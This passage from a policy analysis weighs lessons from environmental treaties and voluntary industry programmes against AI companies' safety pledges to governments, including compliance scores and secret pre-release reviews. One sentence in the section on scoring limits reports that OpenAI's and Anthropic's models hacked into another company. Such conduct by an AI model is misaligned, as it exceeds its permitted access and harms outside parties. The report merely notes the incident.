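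Chayes and Chayes see this as a common and sensible pattern. European and North American governments did much the same with cross-border air pollution, agreeing in 1979 to cooperate, in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions and in 1988 to limit nitrogen oxides.

Downs and colleagues are less impressed by the Montreal Protocol. They cite economists who found that it mostly wrote down cuts polluters were already willing to make, and note that most of the early reductions came before ratification. This is a good objection to treating the first target as a success, but it is weaker against the later phase-out, which went much further and covered many countries that were only beginning to use CFCs on a large scale.

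Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their extra costs. In Gilligan's model, unequal obligations like these attract reluctant states. Members also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?* (Roberts, Parks and Vásquez, 2004) quotes Barrett's view that, with both aid and trade restrictions, no developing country would lose by joining and any country would lose by staying out. In the standard treaty model, by contrast, outsiders do better than members.

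#### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Each country bargained over its own target, and some got very easy terms. According to *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a comparison of several climate agreements, Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 9% and to use a 1990 baseline nearly 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Russia and Ukraine got targets far above what they were likely to emit after their economies shrank, which left them with spare permits to sell.

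Under its minimum participation clause, the Kyoto Protocol could not come into force until countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The US signed but never ratified, objecting in particular that developing countries had no targets. Without the US, the others could not reach 55% unless Russia ratified, so Russia had a strong bargaining position.

Most countries with Kyoto targets met them, but this is weak evidence that the treaty reduced emissions, because the recession after 2008 also cut emissions in countries without targets. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions were well above that target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. A penalty that applies only to members doesn't deter a country that is willing to leave, and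 Canada avoided this one by withdrawing a year after its announcement, as the rules allowed.

The 2012 Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set stricter targets but covered a smaller share of world emissions. The average target, unweighted by country size, rose from a 3.3% cut to a 19.5% cut, but Japan, Russia, Canada and New Zealand took no new targets. The countries with targets accounted for about 27% of world emissions in 2005 under Kyoto but only 13% in 2012 under the Doha amendment, based on adding up the country figures in *Collective Reciprocity*. About a third of that fall came from faster growth in emissions elsewhere, and most of the rest came from countries dropping out. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had gone from a 50% cut to a complete ban and continued to gain members.

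#### Paris

After Doha, governments chose the opposite approach, pledge and review. Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a new target every five years, and each target is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Countries face no penalty for missing their targets, and almost every country joined.

The targets also became more ambitious, at least on paper. *Collective Reciprocity* picks out countries with firm limits on total emissions rather than targets that depend on foreign aid or economic growth. These countries, which produced about 36% of world emissions in 2016, pledged an average cut of 27.5% in their first Paris targets. China isn't among them because it promised to reduce its emissions relative to the size of its economy, which allows total emissions to rise as the economy grows.

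These numbers can change when one large country changes its government. The US left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Without the US, the countries with firm targets would have accounted for about 23% of world emissions in 2016. The Canadian and US withdrawals show that even a generous agreement may lose a large member when that member's goals change.

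#### Did the climate treaties reduce emissions?

*Collective Reciprocity* compares what members emitted with an estimate of what they would have emitted without the treaty. It builds this estimate from countries without targets, giving more weight to those whose earlier emissions followed a similar path, and accounts for richer and more democratic countries being more likely to join. Kyoto had no detectable effect on emissions between 2005 and 2012. Earlier studies of Kyoto had reached mixed conclusions, partly because they made the comparison differently.

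The same test can't work for the Paris Agreement, because almost every country joined. The study instead compares countries with firm targets to those with weaker ones, and again finds no detectable difference up to 2022. If the agreement made all its members do a little more, including those with weak targets, this comparison would miss it. Seven years is also a short time to rebuild an energy system. The result is good evidence that firmer targets didn't produce faster cuts, but only weak evidence that the agreement as a whole had no effect.

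The same method did find an effect for the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to hydrofluorocarbons. These gases had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. After the amendment, emissions fell sharply among countries that joined it. The method can therefore detect a treaty's effect if it is large enough. These were also largely the same governments, acting in the same years, on another problem whose solution benefits every country.

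*Collective Reciprocity* attributes the difference to how members can respond to a breach. Under Kyoto and Paris, they can only threaten to cut their own emissions less, which hurts everyone and, as the treaty models showed, may not be believable. The Montreal Protocol lets them withhold trade from only the country that stays out or breaks the rules. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from a simpler one the study also raises, that hydrofluorocarbons may just be easier to cut because they are a small part of all greenhouse gases.

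### What leniency contributed

All three agreements were lenient in some way, so leniency alone can't explain why only the Montreal Protocol clearly worked. It started with a modest target, gave poorer countries more time and helped countries that failed to submit reports. But it also had trade restrictions and a fund, and chemical companies turned out to be able to solve the problem at a reasonable price.

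The order in which countries joined helps to separate the effects of leniency, trade restrictions and funding. The 1987 text already included the longer deadlines and the trade restrictions, but China and India stayed out. Both joined soon after richer members agreed in 1990 to create the fund. Leniency and the threat of lost trade were apparently not enough to bring in the two largest developing countries, and they probably joined because of the money. This fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding on assistance, although it is evidence from only two countries.

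Substitutes were probably the main reason the tightening was possible. Once chemical companies had replacements for CFCs in most uses, a complete ban cost industrialised countries much less than it would have in 1985. Governments that tried to tighten Kyoto in 2012 had no similarly cheap replacement for coal and oil. A low first standard gave countries time to learn what a higher one would cost, but it didn't make the higher one affordable.

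Leniency therefore mattered less than its supporters sometimes claim. It helped bring countries into all three agreements, and under the Montreal Protocol it meant that they were already members when a stricter rule became practical. Under the Kyoto Protocol, easy targets persuaded reluctant countries to sign but produced few extra cuts. The Paris Agreement drew in nearly every country by letting each set its own target, but there is not yet clear evidence that members with tougher targets do more.

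#### The selection problem

The treaty record can't provide clear evidence on the trade-off between stringency and participation because governments choose which treaties to write and which to join. Where negotiations failed because the problem was too hard, there is no treaty to study. Bernauer and colleagues accept that the toughest problems may never reach the stage they examined, and that negotiators may already have lowered the targets to attract members. They therefore think their figures probably understate how much strict targets deter countries from joining. Among the treaties that exist, those with low costs attract countries that were ready to comply anyway, which makes leniency look more successful than it is.

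The same problem affects any count of how many promises AI companies have kept, since they too choose what to sign. Finding out whether a pledge changed anything requires comparing signatories' behavior with their own earlier behavior and with that of similar companies that didn't sign. Few such companies exist, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most of them are in several pledges at once.

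#### Equivalents for AI

Governments have some equivalents of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. They can withhold contracts or export licences for advanced chips from a single company that stays out, without asking the signatories to become less careful. This would give a developer that wants those things a reason to join, though it works less well on companies in countries with their own suppliers.

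Financial aid fits AI commitments less well, because the leading AI companies are much richer than the countries the ozone fund was meant for. Help could still matter for smaller developers, for instance if governments or larger companies gave them free access to tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest equivalent to a cheap substitute for ozone-depleting chemicals would be a safety method that hardly slows a company down. If researchers found one, an organiser could tighten a pledge with much less risk of losing members.

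The timetable is the hardest part to copy. Montreal took five years to get from a research agreement to a planned ban, which was fast for a treaty. But an AI company given even two extra years to meet a safety standard may release several generations of models before the standard applies to it.

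## Voluntary environmental programmes for companies

Most AI pledges come from companies, so their closest precedents are programmes in which companies promise to go beyond environmental law, rather than treaties, which bind governments. Researchers have studied one such programme, Responsible Care, in particular detail. The US chemical industry's trade association started it in 1989. In its first decade, Responsible Care was lenient and gained members, but the main studies of its effect on toxic pollution found no improvement.

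### A shared reputation

A cleaner river benefits everyone, including companies that keep polluting it. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes voluntary programmes as clubs that add a benefit only members get, which is a good reputation. Customers or regulators who can't inspect every company may trust the ones that have joined.

Because members share this reputation, weak members can benefit from it while damaging it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies belong to a club, and membership is worth 10 to each of them if all ten are careful. Being careful reduces a company's payoff by 4, and each careless member lowers the value of membership by 1 for everyone. If all ten are careful, each gets 6. If one stops taking care, it gets 9 and the others drop to 5. Once seven are careless, membership is worth only 3, so the remaining careful companies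 each get −1 and would do better to leave.

Expulsion can prevent this. If the club catches and expels at least one in three careless members, the first company has nothing to gain from carelessness. The threat of expulsion works because an expelled company loses the benefit of the club's reputation, though it still benefits from the cleaner air.

Without such a threat, economists expect careless companies to be especially keen to join (adverse selection) and members to take less care after joining (moral hazard). King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that membership can also work as a kind of legal insurance. A company accused of causing damage can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Wildeford hopes that common industry standards will make careless AI developers easier to sue, but a pledge could protect those developers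 instead if courts treat signing it as proof of care.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company could do little about this alone.

The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. Companies had to reduce waste continually, but they decided how and by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy this rule by using less office paper. Each year, companies graded their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders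 but had never done so, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme.

#### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic emissions that factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect given its size and branch of the industry.

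Members polluted more than comparable non-members and more often worked in heavily polluting branches of the industry. They were also larger and better known. The association had nearly as many members before the programme began, so although this pattern resembles adverse selection, most members can't have joined to use the programme as cover for their pollution. King and Lenox also found no sign that the mix of members got worse after 1990.

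Members then improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

Comparing the years before and after the launch gives clearer evidence. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

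Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, doubted that King and Lenox had separated the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. They also distrusted the figures King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To address this, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, even though the pressure in New Jersey did not directly change that plant's pollution. They also used membership of the trade association before 1989. The method fails if the company applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, although they found no problem in their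 statistical checks.

The final version of this study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of average reductions.

An earlier draft with 2,735 plants found no clear average effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Even a 2% reduction would be a very small benefit for a programme that promised continual reductions.

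### Adding outside checks

The association gradually became stricter. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to implement all the practices, and began giving a committee of its board the names of companies that were behind. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the list. Members could also ask for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000.

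After criticism of the programme's results, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside body.

This let researchers test the effect of outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the change. They found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant average effect on their frequency or severity.

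The reason may be what the auditors examined. In the earlier, optional reviews, a team checked whether a company had a documented plan for a chemical spill, for example, but not whether the plan worked. A company can pass such a review without reducing its emissions. If the compulsory certification had the same weakness, the results are not surprising.

Even before certification was introduced, Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership improved their safety record. An explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, so members had their own reasons to apply the programme's safety lessons. They had less reason to cut emissions that cost them little and that few people noticed.

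This is a more hopeful precedent for preventing AI disasters that would also hurt the developer, though it is less encouraging for precautions that mostly protect other people, such as stopping a model from helping a criminal.

#### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. Outside auditors certify that companies meet it, but it doesn't set pollution limits. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that those that became certified got better at complying with government regulations. They suggest that the standard works by fixing the management problems that cause violations, which also benefits the company.

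Better legal compliance does not necessarily mean lower pollution, since a plant can obey the law and emit as much as before. In a later study, *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) described the effect of voluntary programmes on pollution as still in dispute. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) adds that most research looks at only one kind of pollution or at legal compliance, and may therefore miss other benefits. Outside audits thus seem to help companies do what the law already requires, but these studies provide little evidence that audits make a voluntary standard more demanding in practice.

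### Programmes that expel members

In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using data on over 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises their finding that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

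Nash describes the rules of four programmes in these industries as they stood around 2000:

| Programme | Outside check | Strongest sanction in use |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Optional | Naming laggards to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forestry and paper) | Optional | Expulsion |
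| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | None yet | Little beyond peer pressure |

Expulsion may not be the cause. Lenox calls that explanation speculation, and four programmes in different industries are too few to test it, since other differences between them may matter. For instance, textile companies could choose whether to join their association's programme, and those that joined tended to supply clothing brands that had their own codes.

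A strict club may also have an excellent record without making any company cleaner, simply because cleaner companies join while dirty ones stay out and carry on as before. In laboratory experiments, groups that could expel members contributed more, but Nash knew of no study that measured whether the distributors' programme reduced pollution.

The distributors' programme offers a precedent for the company in the White House accord that has no auditor by its deadline. Members had to submit their first self-assessment by 1 July 1992, and the association suspended several that didn't. All of them later met the requirement and rejoined. The association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in an outside review of their policies, and another nine after a 1998 vote made on-site audits compulsory. But it gave companies a year to correct any faults that auditors found.

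The chemical distributors' programme could be strict because its members needed the manufacturers' business. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a single audit was easier for a distributor than a separate one from every supplier. Large customers might give AI companies a similar reason to accept audits. But the leading AI companies have more bargaining power than a chemical distributor, and a pledge with six members is too small to lose many of them.

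### The case for keeping weak members

Weak members have the most to learn and may learn from strong ones, which would be a good reason to keep them. The trade association ran many workshops where companies could exchange methods. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, Responsible Care had a less harmful effect at plants that had polluted more in the past, which they thought might reflect shared methods or pressure from other members. But they found a statistically clear reduction in pollution in only about 1% of cases among participating plants.

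Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members of Responsible Care, which found that some rethought how they worked, while others did little more than write down what they already did. King and Lenox add that information flowed most easily between companies that were already advanced. The most consistent changes were in how members dealt with local communities and distributors. The programme may therefore have improved distributors' behaviour more than members' behaviour.

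Membership may also lead regulators to treat a company more leniently. From 1991, over 1,200 firms joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme and promised to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators scrutinised members less, that companies joined partly for this reason, and that pollution fell in return.

Researchers disagree about whether the 33/50 programme worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two studies that found it effective and three that found it ineffective. The programme also counted cuts that companies had made since 1988, before it existed, so reaching its targets is weak evidence that it worked. A company that has already received lighter scrutiny also has less reason to keep its promise.

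Comparisons between members and non-members could miss some benefits. If a voluntary programme and the threat of regulation behind it lead the whole industry to improve, both groups become cleaner and the difference between them may not change. Total toxic emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied. But non-members were improving faster than members, so the industry-wide decline is a weak argument for overlooking members' failures.

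### Applying the evidence to AI

King and Lenox could do their study only because the law forced factories to report emissions. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent measure, because experts who grade AI companies judge their policies and practices rather than measure harm. The nearest substitute might be the incident reports that the US government asked for in October 2026, but they would serve this purpose only if non-signatories also had to file them and somebody checked for missing ones.

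The small number of AI companies makes statistical comparison even harder. Researchers can detect a small average difference among thousands of plants, but among six signatories, one unusual company could produce the same difference by chance.

Adverse selection is also less of a concern when almost every leading company signs. The bigger danger then is that signatories do less than they promised because the pledge has relieved some of the pressure on them. A careless AI company may find it harder to escape notice than a careless chemical company did, since the public knows the main AI developers by name. But a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for all of them, which gives careful companies a reason to care what the others do.

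The nuclear power industry is closer in size to the frontier AI industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation made them compete less than chemical companies, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the institute showed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. An auditor hired by an AI company would have comparable influence only if a bad report could reach somebody with the power to delay a model.

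## What AI companies promised governments and what they did

AI companies have a much shorter record than chemical companies, and outsiders can usually check only whether a company has published something. Judged by what they have published, the leading developers have kept most of their promises to governments since 2023, while other signatories have kept far fewer. None of the published texts sets a penalty for failing to keep the promises.

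| Pledge | Who signed | What was new | What companies did | What happened to those that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, then 8 more, then Apple | Broad promises on testing, security and openness, with no test of when a company had kept them | By the end of 2024, had published evidence of keeping about half of them, on average | No penalty, and no official monitoring |
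| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations, then 20 | A published safety framework by February 2025 | By December 2025, 12 had published one and 2 had published something narrower | They remained signatories |
| US review before release, August 2026 | Several large developers, with no public list | Probably little, but the terms are secret | Unknown, though the government was already reviewing models | Unknown |
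| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Outside auditors and oversight by a board committee | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | No penalty announced |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They would test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they would study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July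 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Duball reports that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, so on that wording the promises still apply.

Company promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others given as examples of that frontier. The pledge therefore did not require a company to test a new model that was slightly weaker than the best on the market.

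That wording would probably have given much of the September group little to do, and the White House changed it when they joined. The new version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so even a company far behind the leaders had duties whenever it improved on its own work. The White House widened the membership while making the terms more demanding for weaker developers, whereas the treaty models predict easier terms for reluctant newcomers.

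#### How far companies kept the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the White House text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched material the 16 companies had published themselves up to the end of 2024. They gave a company a point on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

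The average company earned 52% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The detailed scores differ slightly from these figures, mainly because Palantir has full marks there for protecting weights but is one of the 11 zeros in the text. With Palantir's three points, the average for that commitment would be 23%.

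Companies mostly kept the promises that suited them or took little effort. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. All 16 also belonged to a forum on AI safety, because they had joined a consortium that the government's AI Safety Institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list. This pattern fits Downs and colleagues' argument that high compliance with treaties usually means the treaties require little.

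Vague wording also made some promises easy to keep. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Chayes and Chayes listed unclear wording among the innocent causes of treaty breaches, but here it helped Meta comply.

The White House did not set up a system for monitoring the promises or telling the public about progress. On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied.

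#### Did the newcomers lower compliance?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%. Each expansion lowered the overall average, first to 56% and then to 53%.

This doesn't mean that any company did less because weaker ones had joined. Testing that would require scores for the first seven companies from both before and after September 2023, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

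Scores also varied more with whether a company was a leading developer than with when it signed. Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside the forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were a better match for the commitments. If so, the pledge didn't cause the difference between the companies.

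Perhaps the later signatories simply had less to disclose. A company that hardly builds models has few weights to protect, and Wang and colleagues think that this promise made little sense for some of the companies that signed it. Grouping their detailed scores by date of signing gives a rough test:

| Commitment | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 97% |
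| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 38% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% |
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% |
| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% |

The gap between the groups stays at about 24 percentage points when the commitment on protecting model weights is left out, so a lack of models to protect does not seem to explain it. On another commitment, a lack of models raised scores, because companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on marking such models' output. Leaving out both commitments widens the gap to 28 points.

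The largest gap is in rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which any company with an AI product can offer. Salesforce, for example, earned no points because it doesn't specify that its reward programme for software flaws covers AI systems. Cohere and Stability AI, whose main business is building models, scored 43% and 37% overall, slightly below the average for their group.

Having less to disclose can therefore explain only part of the gap. Some of the rest may be because small companies have fewer people to run tests and write them up. Staffing can't explain Apple's score, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off and may have needed more time.

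The nine later companies earned 111 of the 256 points awarded to all 16, but 31 of those 111 were for marking audio and images, where some companies passed without doing anything. Most of the nine were also well behind the developers of the best general-purpose models, so their precautions probably did little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The study contains no evidence that admitting them did harm.

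#### What scores from public documents miss

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise in private. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check a promise than that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies can have good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators on protecting weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

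The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 76% of cases. This is only moderate agreement, because companies earned the point in about half of all cases, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a difference of one or two indicators between companies means very little. The 24-point gap between the two groups is much harder to attribute to the scoring.

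A company can score high without being safe, because it can earn the point for reporting its safety evaluations whether the results are reassuring or alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest scores, and by early August 2026 both had confirmed that their models had hacked into another company (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first of these incidents. The scores stop at the end of 2024, so the later events don't contradict them. Companies that disclose a lot may also disclose more of their own failures. Still, the score measured what OpenAI published, so it couldn't show how managers would treat a warning from their own staff.

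The study also can't separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it did to keep each promise and whether it changed its behaviour. Anthropic already has a web page listing its commitments beside its actions. The page makes the company's claims easier to check, but it doesn't show whether those actions are sufficient.

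### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. This promise had a deadline and required a public document, so it was much easier to check than most of the promises made to the White House.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that tracks which companies have published a safety framework. This was the situation in December 2025:

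| | Original 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. The other seven original signatories in the first row had not published one before the summit. Some of them might have published one without the pledge, but their new frameworks are better evidence of a change in behaviour than anything in the White House scores.

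Some of the 12 companies published their frameworks late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025, promised to update it within three months and published the final version in August. If any of the other eight companies has published a framework since December 2025, it was at least ten months late.

IBM and Samsung are examples of partial compliance. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and METR did not count this as a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices, which is unlikely to include the most dangerous models.

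The Seoul text has no procedure for removing a signatory. METR still counted all eight as signatories ten months after the deadline. This is the clearest case of overlooked breaches among AI pledges so far.

It is hard to tell whether this leniency did any damage. In the laboratory experiments, players gave less after they saw others fall short. Several of the companies that published frameworks have since weakened their promises to pause development. A missing framework at Inflection or 01.AI is unlikely to be the cause, because Anthropic and Google compete mainly with each other and with OpenAI, and all three published frameworks.

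Sixty percent of the signatories kept the promise, and they probably account for more than 60% of the risk because they include all of the leading American developers. The main gap is in China. The three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) had published nothing, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had never signed. Nolan (2026) describes the last three companies' models as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier" in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Expelling the signatories that had published nothing would not have helped close this gap. Keeping them as members could let an organiser continue to ask for a framework, though there is no sign that this had worked by December 2025.

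Publishing a framework was also a low standard to meet. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to both xAI, which had published one, and Mistral, which had not.

The commitments did contain one strict promise, that signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and can set them high to avoid ever having to stop, but this promise still goes further than any other in the four pledges.

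### Government review before release

By the summer of 2026, the US government was reviewing some frontier models before companies released them. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed by the end of 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models. In May 2026, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

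On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to write a common framework for government reviews of AI models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have asked for access 90 days before release. The final order asks for "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum but no minimum, and rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. OpenAI said the same week that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

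In June the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again. Forlini also reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. The companies that considered the voluntary framework in August therefore knew that the government could block a model without their consent. Some may have joined for that reason, but none is known to have said so.

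#### The August arrangement

Officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House did not publish it or a list of participants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the text was still secret.

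Most public information about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. According to Nolan's sources and other press reports, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can hand over a model once it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from across the administration review it, with no single agency in charge. The June order had already allowed the government to classify the tests used to decide which models qualify, and had assigned that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

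Most of this appears to go little further than existing practice. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and Nolan notes that submitting nearly finished models was roughly the practice in July. A more demanding reported term would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit access for the developer's own employees. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so a month of limited access could slow their work. The term would also bring some government oversight to this period of internal use, which many earlier proposals had ignored.

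The arrangement appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Reviewing only closed models does little to stop an attacker who looks for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. A review before release would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model, because its developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

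People in the industry disagree about who benefits when companies are left out of the framework. Some expect the excluded companies to catch up more easily because they face fewer obstacles, as outsiders do better than members in the standard treaty model. Others think customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, so exclusion would hurt developers of open-weight models. That would make the framework more like Potoski and Prakash's clubs, whose members gain a reputation that outsiders lack. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published.

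Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the arrangement is. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" that could become more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the rules can't protect the public if only technology companies know them. Both criticisms could be right, because a framework can give officials a lot of informal power over a company without making clear what the company has to do. Secrecy also removes the public pressure that voluntary pledges usually rely on, because outsiders can't tell when a company has fallen short.

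### The September accord

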